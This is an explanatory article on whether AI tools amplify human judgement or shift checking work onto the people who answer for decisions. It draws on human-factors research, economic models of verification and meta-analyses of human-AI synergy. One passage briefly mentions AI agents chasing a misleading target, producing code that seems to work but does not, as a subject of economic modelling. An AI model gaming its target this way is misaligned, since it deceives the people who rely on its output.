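# Whether AI tools amplify human judgement or shift work onto the people who answer for decisions

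## The bicycle analogy and the person who answers for the decision

Apple co-founder Steve Jobs called the personal computer a "bicycle for the mind". He used the comparison from 1980 onwards to argue that a computer extends what a person can already do, much as a bicycle lets a person travel further on the same energy. Economists have since applied the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, offer a rival view. They have argued since the 1980s that when a machine does a job but a person must still answer for the result, the person has to check the work instead of doing it, and that checking takes time and effort. The checking may also fall to someone other than the person who gained from using the machine.

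### Where the analogy comes from

The analogy goes back to a magazine article on the history and engineering of the bicycle. *Bicycle Technology* (Wilson, 1973) compared how much energy animals and machines use to move one gram of their weight one kilometre. A person on foot uses about 0.75 calorie, more than a horse, a salmon or a jet transport. On a bicycle, the same person uses about 0.15 calorie, a fifth as much, and goes three or four times as fast. This made the cyclist the most energy-efficient of the animals and machines compared.

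Wilson also explained why cycling takes less energy than walking. A walker's muscles use energy to hold the body upright, lift it at each step and swing the limbs. A cyclist sits down and avoids most of this work without shifting it to anyone else, which matters for the comparison with AI.

Jobs said in a 1980 talk, "We are building tools that amplify a human ability" (Press, 2014, *Steve Jobs on Starting Apple (1980 Video)*). In the same period, according to Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as 'bicycles for the mind'*, Jobs began to draw the bicycle comparison in a presentation but didn't quite finish it, and Apple ran a two-page advertisement in Scientific American that quoted the phrase. In 1981 Jobs's colleague Rod Holt ordered staff to call the Macintosh project "Bicycle", but gave up after about a month. The best-known wording dates from 1990, when Jobs called the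 computer "the equivalent of a bicycle for our minds" in *Memory and Imagination* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), a film about the Library of Congress. In May of that year, Jobs told GBH, a public broadcaster, that tools can amplify people's inherent abilities "to spectacular magnitudes".

Jobs misremembered part of the article. In his 1990 versions, the condor tops the list until the cyclist beats it, but *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* (2022) points out that the condor was never on the list. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature's Most Efficient Traveler* also softens the ranking, with an updated chart that places cyclists among the most efficient land travellers, roughly in line with swimming animals. Neither correction affects Jobs's point that the same body gets much further with the right tool.

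Applied to mental work, the bicycle analogy means that a person achieves more with the same effort. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes this as more output with less effort and builds a formal model around it. But a cyclist does all the steering and knows at once if something has gone wrong, which may not be true of someone using an AI tool. A person who asks an AI system for a legal memo or a reading of a scan may get an answer that looks sound but is wrong, and may have to redo part of the work to find out.

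### The operator who has to watch the machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described an early form of this problem in factories and on flight decks. Designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails, a job Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible". People cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Their skills also fade without practice, yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average.

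Bainbridge questioned the logic of installing a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's steps at its speed, and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, it is unclear why it should settle a disagreement with the computer. Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

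The puzzle about whose judgement should prevail also arises in office work with AI, and so does the loss of practice. Time can be less of a constraint, since a lawyer can spend an afternoon reading a machine-written contract, while an operator facing a runaway process has minutes.

In *Cognitive Technologies*, David Woods (1985), then a researcher at Westinghouse, imagined the kind of computer consultant that AI developers were trying to build. The user types in the facts the program asks for, the program produces a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user is nominally in charge but is reduced to gathering data and filtering out bad answers, while remaining responsible for the outcome. Woods called the danger a responsibility/authority double bind. The user may end up rejecting every answer, perhaps by finding grounds to call the program unreliable, or may give up the decision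 altogether because the consequences of wrongly overriding the program would be too serious. A referral to a human specialist is different because authority and responsibility generally pass to the specialist together.

Woods saw that everything then depends on how well people can tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and noted that very little was known about this ability. He separated it from the amount of evidence a person wants before accepting or rejecting an answer. Fear of blame may change how much evidence a reviewer wants before overruling the machine, without making the reviewer better at spotting its mistakes.

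Woods's consultant was hypothetical, but Woods pointed to similar trouble with earlier decision aids and automated control rooms. He was criticizing programs that hand over a verdict, not computers in general, and he wanted programs that supply evidence and help a person reach a decision. Such programs are fairly close to what Jobs had in mind, so the two traditions disagree partly about which kind of tool people are using.

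### The same argument about generative AI

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, applies Woods's double bind to systems that write text and code. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Feigh (2026) describes the "verification burden" as the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that a person has partly delegated but is still responsible for. She compares the AI to a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears none of the consequences.

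Feigh gives several reasons why checking is hard. Writers generally know when a draft is done, but checkers have no obvious place to stop because they do not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Any error they find starts another round of correcting and rechecking, while finding none feels like wasted time. People whose machine is usually right also gradually become less vigilant.

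Feigh presents mixed evidence on productivity. She cites real gains in office work, but also a trial in which experienced software developers took longer with AI. In her view, such studies show that the speed of producing a draft is an incomplete measure of productivity, but they do not establish a universal verification "tax". *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) went well beyond what she wrote when it reported her article as an explanation of why AI is "much more trouble than it's worth".

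The double bind can also arise before anyone sees an answer. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, a technology executive, describes a recruiter who approves a candidate from an AI-generated shortlist. The recruiter has the final say but less control over how the choice took shape. Checking the shortlist carefully would not help much, because the candidates the software wrongly dropped are not on it.

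### One decision in five parts

A doctor who acts on a scan does several different things, and AI can take over some of them more fully than others.

*Prediction* means estimating an unknown fact, such as whether a shadow on the scan is a tumour. AI can do this part without human help by turning the image into a probability.

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of *judgement*. Opportunity judgement is the ability to see what is worth doing or improving, such as noticing that a patient's vague complaint deserves a scan. Payoff judgement is the ability to know which action to take once the facts are known or predicted. A one-in-five chance of cancer might justify a biopsy in one patient and a few months' wait in another, depending on age, other illnesses and what the patient wants. The economists acknowledge that generative AI can supply some of both kinds, but somebody still has to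 decide how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

*Action* is the biopsy itself and the paperwork around it. Software can place the order and book the room.

*Verification* means checking whether an AI output is correct and fit for use before relying on it. A second program can do part of this, but Bainbridge's question about alarm systems also applies to that program: who notices when it is not working? A human checker needs to know the subject. According to Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, people who lack that knowledge may not know what a good answer looks like, and may not recognise that something has gone wrong.

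*Answering for the outcome* stays with people, because a program has no licence to lose and cannot pay damages. The accountable human is the person who must justify a decision and face the legal, professional or social consequences if it is wrong. For the scan, that is usually the doctor, although the hospital or the company that sold the software may share the consequences. However, Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, note that the organisation that must explain an automated decision often does not have the evidence it would need to do so.

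### What would count as evidence

The two views can be compared on the quality of decisions, the total hours spent on them, who works those hours, and who takes the blame.

For quality, the bicycle view requires augmentation, which means that a person with AI does better than the same person alone. Synergy, also called complementarity, is a stricter standard that requires the person with AI to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose that of 100 scans, a doctor alone reads 80 correctly, the AI alone reads 90, and the doctor with the AI reads 86. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI does better alone. The doctor might have reached 86 by replacing 4 of the AI's 10 wrong answers with right ones, which are called corrections, and overruling 8 of its right answers. Some of the 6 uncorrected errors may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's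 advice when one's own judgement or the available evidence would have shown it to be wrong.

Jobs didn't have to consider synergy, because a bicycle goes nowhere without a rider. An AI system can often produce an answer by itself, which raises the question of what the person adds. Experiments rarely find synergy on average, which counts against the idea that a human check reliably improves on the machine. This does not refute the bicycle view, which is that people do better with the tool than they would without it.

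Total hours have to include the time everyone spends prompting, reading, checking, correcting and redoing. Fewer total hours for work of the same quality would favour the bicycle view, while a level or rising total would favour the rival view. A fast first draft favours neither view, because it leaves out the time spent on later work. The load a decision places on a person consists of time, mental effort and exposure to blame, so hours measure only part of it.

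The rival view's most distinctive prediction is that time saved by the people who produce drafts should reappear as extra hours for reviewers, supervisors or the people who receive the work. A fall in reviewing time is ambiguous, however, because reviewers may be checking less. Tate and Yang (2026), in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, warn that expert reviewers may resign and that more junior colleagues may replace them, trust the AI more and sign off its work quickly.

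The bicycle view holds up well if the person who bears the consequences of an error also had the time, knowledge and authority to prevent it. The rival view gains support where a reviewer takes the blame for output that he or she had no realistic chance to check. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that workers blame leaders and safety teams more than employees when unreviewed AI safety documents lead to an injury. Such opinion surveys show whom people hold responsible, but those people may not be the ones who lose a job or a lawsuit.

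Both views can be true of the same workplace. In a hypothetical hospital department, junior doctors draft 40 scan reports a day and one consultant signs them. Without AI, each report takes a junior 20 minutes and the consultant 5. An AI tool cuts the drafting to 8 minutes, but the consultant can no longer assume that a junior has looked closely at every image, and now needs 10. The total falls from 25 minutes a report to 18. If the reports also contain fewer errors, the department gains in both quality and time, and the bicycle analogy holds for the juniors. But the consultant, who still answers for every report, now spends 6 hours 40 minutes a day signing them instead of 3 hours 20.

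If the juniors then use their spare time to draft 60 reports a day, signing them takes the consultant 10 hours. The department's total rises from 16 hours 40 minutes to 18 hours, even though each report takes less time than before. The consultant can work late or read less closely, and only the late work would show up in a record of hours.

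## Economic models of judgement and checking

Economists disagree about what becomes scarce when a machine can produce a draft or a diagnosis for almost nothing. Agrawal and colleagues, in their model of the bicycle analogy, argue that it is human judgement. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think it is the human time needed to check the machine's work, along with the capacity to pay for its mistakes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) Both groups use mathematical models, so their conclusions depend on their assumptions, including who bears the cost of an error.

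### Prediction and judgement

The bicycle model grew out of an earlier one in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), which treated AI as a way to make prediction cheaper and asked what a person still has to add. In one example, a program can estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but the bank still has to work out what each kind of mistake would cost. The economists defined judgement as working out these payoffs, and assumed that it takes time and that only people can do it.

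In one economic model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that could turn out better or worse. Judgement means working out the risky action's payoffs, and someone who has not done this takes the safe action. Even a perfect prediction does not change that choice, because knowing the facts of the case does not reveal what the risky action would yield. Prediction and judgement therefore make each other more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

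### Why effort falls while value rises

The 2025 model follows one person improving one piece of work, such as an engineer refining a design. In each round the engineer spots something to improve with probability γ (gamma), which measures opportunity judgement. The engineer then chooses how much effort e to put in. The result also depends on skill s, and the net benefit of the round is

M = v(se) − c(e),

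where v is the value of the improvement and c is the cost of the effort. The work ends in the first round in which the engineer sees nothing left to improve. After each improvement the engineer faces the same prospects as at the start, so the total value V satisfies V = γ(M + V), which gives

V = γM/(1 − γ).

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the average number of improvements the engineer makes, which is one if γ is 0.5 and four if γ is 0.8.

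Agrawal and colleagues define a cognitive tool by two properties. At any given level of effort, it makes success more likely or the work less burdensome. It also reduces the net benefit of an extra unit of effort, as when software has already done most of a calculation. The second property leads the engineer to put in less effort. M still rises, because the engineer would be better off with the tool even at the old level of effort, and will change that level only if doing so is better still. V rises with M. The fall in effort therefore follows from the definition of a tool and is not a finding about AI. Software that made extra effort more rewarding would fall outside the model.

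The tool adds γ/(1 − γ) times the increase in M. Someone who spots more improvements can use the tool more often, so opportunity judgement always makes the tool more valuable.

In the general version of the model, payoff judgement is α (alpha), the chance that a person can put a success to use. The value of an attempt is pαΔ, where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds and Δ is what a success is worth. For a physician with an AI diagnostic tool, p is the chance of a correct diagnosis and α is the chance of knowing a treatment for the condition. The more likely a physician is to know a treatment, the more they gain from a better diagnosis.

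This holds only if success is more likely with the tool than without it. The tool raises the chance of success at any given level of effort, but the person also makes less effort, which can leave success less likely overall. That never happens in the physician example, because the economists assume that AI adds a fixed amount to the physician's own skill and effort. It can happen in the general model, and then people with better payoff judgement gain less from the tool than others do.

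This example uses a special case that Agrawal and colleagues solve exactly, in which the chance of success is √(se + θ), effort costs e, and θ (theta) is the quality of the tool. For an engineer with s = 1, α = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the best effort without a tool is 0.64, attempts succeed 80% of the time, and M is 0.64. With a tool of quality 0.36, the engineer cuts effort to 0.28 and still succeeds 80% of the time, so M rises to 1.00. The tool adds 0.36 to total value for an engineer who averages one improvement, and 1.44 for one who averages four.

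A less skilled engineer, with s = 0.8, goes from 0.51 to 0.96 and almost catches up. Agrawal and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which less experienced staff gained most from AI, but they expect the gaps to widen again as tools improve and differences in opportunity judgement matter more. Payoff judgement does not affect the gain in this special case, since an engineer with α = 0.7 also gains 0.36.

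Agrawal and colleagues describe V as the expected quality of the work, but V is net of the cost of effort, so it can rise while the work gets worse. Suppose a different tool let the first engineer succeed 70% of the time at an effort cost of 0.1. M would rise from 0.64 to 1.02, although failures would rise from 20% to 30%. That trade makes sense for someone working alone, but a patient might not agree to it.

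Total effort can also rise, as the economists mention in a footnote. If the tool also helped the engineer spot opportunities, and raised γ from 0.5 to 0.8, the engineer would make four improvements at an effort of 0.28 each instead of one at 0.64. Total effort would rise from 0.64 to 1.12.

Until the section on teams, the model has only one person, who saves the effort, gets the full value of a success and bears the full loss from a failure. That loss is usually just the wasted effort, though in the physician example, treating the wrong disease also does harm. Checking is implicit in α, a fixed ability that takes no time to use. In the application to writing, α includes reading the output and deciding whether it does the job.

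It would count against the model if people put more effort into each improvement with AI than without it, including time spent reading and correcting, or if AI were worth less to people who are good at seeing what to improve. The closest test that Agrawal and colleagues cite is a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés at a university debating competition. An AI tool made weaker debaters clearer and stronger debaters more credible and better at refutation. This fits the distinction between skill and judgement, although the experiment did not measure judgement separately.

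### Automation and control of a team

Agrawal and colleagues also ask when a fully automatic system beats a person with a tool. Because someone has to set the system's judgement in advance, they assume the system spots only a fraction of the opportunities a person would see and can use only a fraction of the successes a person could.

Small losses build up over repeated rounds. If an engineer's γ is 0.8 and the automatic system's is 90% as high, the system makes about 2.6 improvements on average instead of four, so it has to earn 1.56 times as much from each one. It needs about 1.00 per improvement to match the engineer without a tool, and 1.56 to match the engineer with one. If its payoff judgement is also 90% as good as the engineer's, it can earn at most 1.44, even if it never fails and costs nothing to run. That is enough to beat the unaided engineer but not the engineer with the tool.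 The economists call this a paradox, because better tools can make full automation less attractive.

The paradox arises only if the tool improves while the automatic system does not. Catalini and colleagues object that AI systems increasingly learn from records of expert decisions and take over the judgement that the bicycle model reserves for people. In their view, the gap in judgement between people and AI keeps shrinking, and checking limits what people can do.

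The bicycle paper's section on teams is closer to the split between producers and reviewers. One specialist is better at spotting opportunities and the other at judging payoffs, and each message between them has a fixed cost. If the payoff specialist carries out the improvements, the opportunity specialist has to report every opportunity. If the opportunity specialist carries them out, they only have to report the successful results for evaluation. This saves messages, but the cost of reporting each success acts as a tax on it, so the opportunity specialist puts in less effort.

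With the first engineer's numbers and a message cost of 0.2, the team earns 0.49 per opportunity when the opportunity specialist is in charge and 0.44 when the payoff specialist is. But attempts succeed 70% of the time under the opportunity specialist and 80% under the payoff specialist, so the arrangement that is best for the team as a whole may again produce more failures.

Agrawal and colleagues expect better tools to narrow differences in implementation skill, which would tend to move control towards people with better judgement. Desktop publishing, for example, moved control from typesetters to editors. But their model gives a message the same cost however long the recipient needs to check it.

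### The time account for one document

In a hypothetical example that counts checking time, a producer writes a document in 60 minutes, and the reviewer who answers for it reads it in 10. With AI, the producer spends 5 minutes and the reviewer spends 20 checking. Three documents in ten also need 40 minutes of repairs, which adds an average of 12 minutes per document. The finished documents are equally good with or without AI.

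| Minutes | Producer | Checking | Expected repairs | Reviewer's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, one document | 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| With AI, one document | 5 | 20 | 12 | 32 | 37 |
| With AI, checking takes 60 minutes | 5 | 60 | 12 | 72 | 77 |
| With AI, two documents | 10 | 40 | 24 | 64 | 74 |

The total time falls by almost half, but the reviewer's time more than triples. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs more than two and a half times as much as an hour of the producer's, the document costs more to make with AI than without it.

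If checking takes 60 minutes, perhaps because the reviewer has to redo the research, the total rises to 77 minutes and the tool wastes time. The break-even point is 53 minutes of checking. If output doubles instead, two documents take 74 minutes, barely more than one used to take. That is a large gain if somebody needed the second document, which is a matter of opportunity judgement, but the reviewer's work rises from 10 minutes to 64.

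Without AI, one reviewer can keep up with six producers, but one producer using AI at full capacity makes enough documents for more than six reviewers.

The reviewer's load depends partly on how the firm organises the work. If faulty documents go back to the producer, the producer spends 17 minutes on average and the reviewer 20, and the total stays the same. The load also depends on the task. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) distinguishes editability, how easily a person can bring AI output up to the required quality, from verifiability, whether a manager can judge the quality without the worker's help. In this example, poor editability would lengthen the 40-minute repairs, and poor verifiability would lengthen the 20-minute check.

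The producer may have no reason to care how much time the reviewer spends. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a worker who uses a large language model (LLM) and a client who bears the whole cost of verifying the result. If that cost is fixed, it does not affect which LLM the worker picks or how much the worker spends on using it. It can only lead the client to give up on the arrangement.

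### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Catalini and colleagues model a whole economy that runs short of reviewers. Each task in it has two costs. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it keeps falling as these grow. The cost of verifying it is

w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show up, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years, during which the person who approved it remains answerable. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. More computing power does not directly change any of the three.

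Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than a worker, and have a person check the result when checking fits their budget. Suppose that harder tasks also take longer to reveal mistakes, that firms can automate the easiest 50% of tasks, and that they can afford to have experts check the easiest 60%. Every automated task then gets checked. If advances in computing let firms automate the easiest 90%, a third of the automated tasks go unchecked, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

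The capacity to bear liability becomes scarce for the same reason. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to sell guaranteed outcomes and to compete on enough capital to pay for failures and records good enough to make checking cheap. In their model, accountability affects how much a firm spends on checking. A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will spend more, while one that bears only a small part of the harm has reason to use unchecked AI and leave the rest of the cost to others.

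They also expect human review to get worse over time. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and AI takes that work away from juniors. Experts' corrections also become training data, which helps automate the experts' jobs. In the simplest version of the model, experience builds up with hands-on work and simulated practice and fades at a constant rate. If total practice falls by a quarter, experience eventually falls by a quarter too. In the example above, the share of tasks that experts can affordably check would drop from 60% to 45%, and half of the automated work would go unchecked.

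This result depends heavily on the assumption that checking teaches people nothing. Suppose experts divide their time between hands-on work and checking, and the hands-on share falls from 60% to 20%. In the model, their experience falls by two thirds. If an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of hands-on work, their experience would fall by a quarter, and if it taught just as much, their experience would not fall at all. Bainbridge's point that operators lose their skills while watching a machine suggests that checking teaches less than doing, although analysing a document is more active work than watching a dial.

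The erosion result assumes that the expert's wage is fixed, so checking costs more as experience falls. Elsewhere Catalini and colleagues suppose that wages rise faster than experience, and their formula then implies that less experienced reviewers check at lower cost. Erosion could still follow if a shortage of experts pushed up the pay of those who remained.

Part of the claim is also true by definition. Once a firm can turn a check into a measurable test, such as a program that tests other programs, Catalini and colleagues stop counting it as human verification, so whatever remains is bound to look hard to automate. They let firms use one AI to check another cheaply, but assume the two share many blind spots. How far this is true depends on the systems and the task. Fahn and Li, two economists at the University of Hong Kong, point to mathematics as the clearest exception, because proof-checking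 software such as Lean can verify a proof precisely, but they add that most organisational work is not like this.

Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI as evidence that juniors are losing the work that trains them. Their model would predict this fall, but it does not show that reviewers have become worse at reviewing. Evidence against the model would include finding that, in work without automatic tests, review time per document fell as fast as drafting time without more errors getting through. It would also include finding that people who had learned mainly by checking caught as many errors as people who had learned by doing.

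### Who has a reason to check

Firms may not neglect checking as much as Catalini and colleagues fear. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who can pay for verification that stops AI agents from chasing a misleading target, such as code that seems to work but does not do what the firm needs. In the model, owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. If all firms verified more, useful production and wages would rise, and each owner would earn less than expected. Shifting a little spending from extra AI capacity to verification would still make society better off.

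Inside a firm, the person who checks may bear only part of the loss from a missed error. Suppose the reviewer in the time account skims each document for 10 minutes and catches half of the faulty ones. The reviewer's average time per document, including repairs, falls from 32 minutes to 16, but 15 of every 100 documents go out with errors. A full check is worth the extra 16 minutes to anyone who loses more than about 107 minutes, or the equivalent, for each missed error. If the firm loses ten hours for each missed error and the reviewer loses one, a full check is better for the firm but skimming is better for the reviewer.

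*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap. A worker decides whether to hand a task to AI and how thoroughly to check the answer. As in the time account, the cost of handing over the task is the cost of checking plus the expected cost of redoing any work that fails the check.

In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, who gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. If the worker is so bad at spotting AI errors that checking is pointless, handing over the task lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The worker's expected loss is 1.4, so the worker will hand over the task whenever it would take more than 1.4 in effort. The employer's expected loss is 2.6, offset by at most 1.5 in saved effort.

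Better AI can make this worse. If the task takes 1 unit of effort, the same worker does it personally when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. When the AI improves to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 by handing over the task, which is less than the effort saved. The worker therefore switches, and the success rate falls from the worker's 75% to the AI's 70%. Workers who are good at spotting AI errors can do better with AI than without it, so in this model access to AI widens the gap between good and bad checkers.

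Huang and colleagues also calculated the model's quantities for one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 of 38 cases, the AI alone in 14 cases, and the clinician with AI in 15. With AI, time per case fell by about a third. By their calculation, more than 90% of the remaining time went on checking, which caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between the clinician alone and the clinician with AI could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test. Still, under V in the bicycle model, this pattern of less effort and slightly worse results could count as an improvement.

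Fahn and Li argue that AI makes it harder for employers to use pay to encourage more careful checking. Employers reward the documents and slides they can see, while careful checking is slow and mostly invisible. When anyone can produce a polished document with little effort, polish no longer shows that the author took care.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, put the argument into a model. The firm cannot see how careful a worker is, only whether the result is good. Careful work always turns out well and careless work sometimes does. To make care worthwhile, the firm has to pay for good results at least

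(cost of careful work − cost of careless work) / (1 − q),

where the costs are the worker's effort and q is the chance that careless work turns out well.

Suppose careful work always produces a good result, while careless work does so with probability q = 0.6. Careful work costs the worker 10 and careless work costs 4, so the firm has to pay 15 for a good result to make care worthwhile. AI then lowers the two costs to 8 and 1. Because the cost of careless work falls by more, the necessary payment rises to 17.5. If a good result is worth 40 to the firm, its profit from careful work falls from 25 to 22.5. It can now earn 23 by paying a flat wage of 1 and accepting careless work, assuming the worker has no better offer, so it stops asking for care. The worker's gain from having the job falls from 5 to zero. The firm is also worse off than before AI, but it may not be able to prevent this, because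 workers can use chatbots without telling anyone.

The result depends on the assumption that the firm can withhold pay but cannot fine the worker. It therefore applies less well to doctors or lawyers who could lose their licences, because that risk gives them a reason to be careful at no cost to the employer. Fahn and colleagues predict that incentive pay will fall for workers with few other options, even when their tasks stay the same. They also predict that differences in performance and pay within the same job will narrow.

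Fahn and Li's argument would fail if AI saved more effort on careful work than on careless work, which might happen with a tool that pointed reviewers to the most likely errors. They suggest other remedies, such as agreeing on specifications and tests before the AI starts work and promoting people for catching subtle errors. They expect that without such changes, firms will narrow jobs to work that is easy to measure and check.

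## Laboratory experiments: the average result

Laboratory experiments measure directly how much people gain from AI, whereas the answer from an economic model depends on numbers that the modeller assumes. Researchers give people a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, let some of them see an AI's answer, and compare the scores. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

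### The 2024 meta-analysis

The best-known summary of this research is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. There are more results than experiments because many experiments tested several versions of a task or measured several outcomes.

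The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure called Hedges' g. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation s, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

g = J × (average with AI − average of the comparison group) / s.

The factor J = 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants in the two groups, corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect size in small samples. With 40 participants, J is 0.98. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

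Augmentation compares people using AI with people working alone, and g was 0.64. Synergy compares them with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, and g was −0.23. Suppose people average 60 out of 100 on a test, the AI averages 69, and the standard deviation is 10. People using the AI would then average between 66 and 67, well above people working alone and slightly below the AI alone.

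| | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy when creating | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy when the human was better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

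Deciding meant choosing among set options or giving a number, while creating meant producing something open-ended, such as a text. The estimate for creating is based on few results and could be zero, but it is significantly higher than the estimate for deciding. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to the AI. In most decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

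Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. In one set of experiments, participants used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their explanation would fit Woods's view that everything depends on telling a machine's right answers from its wrong ones, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

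The results also vary widely around the average. In 44% of the 315 decision results that measured accuracy, the person with AI beat both the person alone and the AI alone. A negative average therefore does not mean that synergy is unattainable. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone said it would be wrong for companies to give up on combining people with AI. The augmentation estimate may be too high, because statistical tests suggested that researchers more readily publish studies that find AI helps people.

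### Much weaker AI, and an update

The AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than those of 2026. Most did one narrow job, such as labelling an image or predicting a price. Just over half of the results came from deep-learning models, and many of the rest from simpler statistical ones. In 65 cases, the researchers simulated the AI's answers instead of using a working system. The search period ended only seven months after ChatGPT came out.

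*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 100 simulated days of office work. A model released in April 2026 completed 20% of the days without a mistake, and one released in November completed 68%.

Better AI could raise or lower synergy. In the 2024 data, synergy was −0.59 with the simpler models and −0.02 with deep learning, which suggests that people combine better with more capable systems. But synergy was also negative on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people alone, and stronger AI does so on more tasks.

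An update for generative AI again found negative synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other differences between the experiments could explain this.

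The synergy estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The update covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models tested were probably out of date by the time it appeared. Both meta-analyses count faster work as better performance where an experiment measured time, so their averages mix the quality of decisions with the time spent on them.

### Whether participants had a fair chance

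Some researchers think the negative average is due more to the experiments than to the people in them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Participants received outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each case, in only 10 of the papers. Without it, people can hardly learn when the AI is reliable.

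Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without feedback. Their intervals are Bayesian, so each has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

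Both effects with feedback could be zero or negative. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is somewhat stronger, especially when the AI explained its answers. In that case, the estimated gain from feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. Without feedback, an explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

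Berger and colleagues stress that their results are correlational. None of the 74 papers compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for other features of the experiments one at a time, but the estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 results.

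Even if feedback produces synergy, many people who answer for decisions get little feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home, for example, may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong. The more hopeful estimates apply best to work in which mistakes show up quickly and someone tells the person who made them.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They examined 39 studies of decisions made with AI, all of which had concluded that people decided badly in some way. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the experiment. In the other 29, even a perfectly rational participant would have had to guess.

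Hullman and colleagues describe a traveller who sees an AI's warning that a flight will be late. In a simplified version, the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a warning is right 80% of the time and the traveller should take it seriously. If only one flight in twenty is late, a warning is right 17% of the time. A participant who does not know how common delays are cannot tell how much weight to give the warning, so it makes little sense to accuse them of trusting the AI too much.

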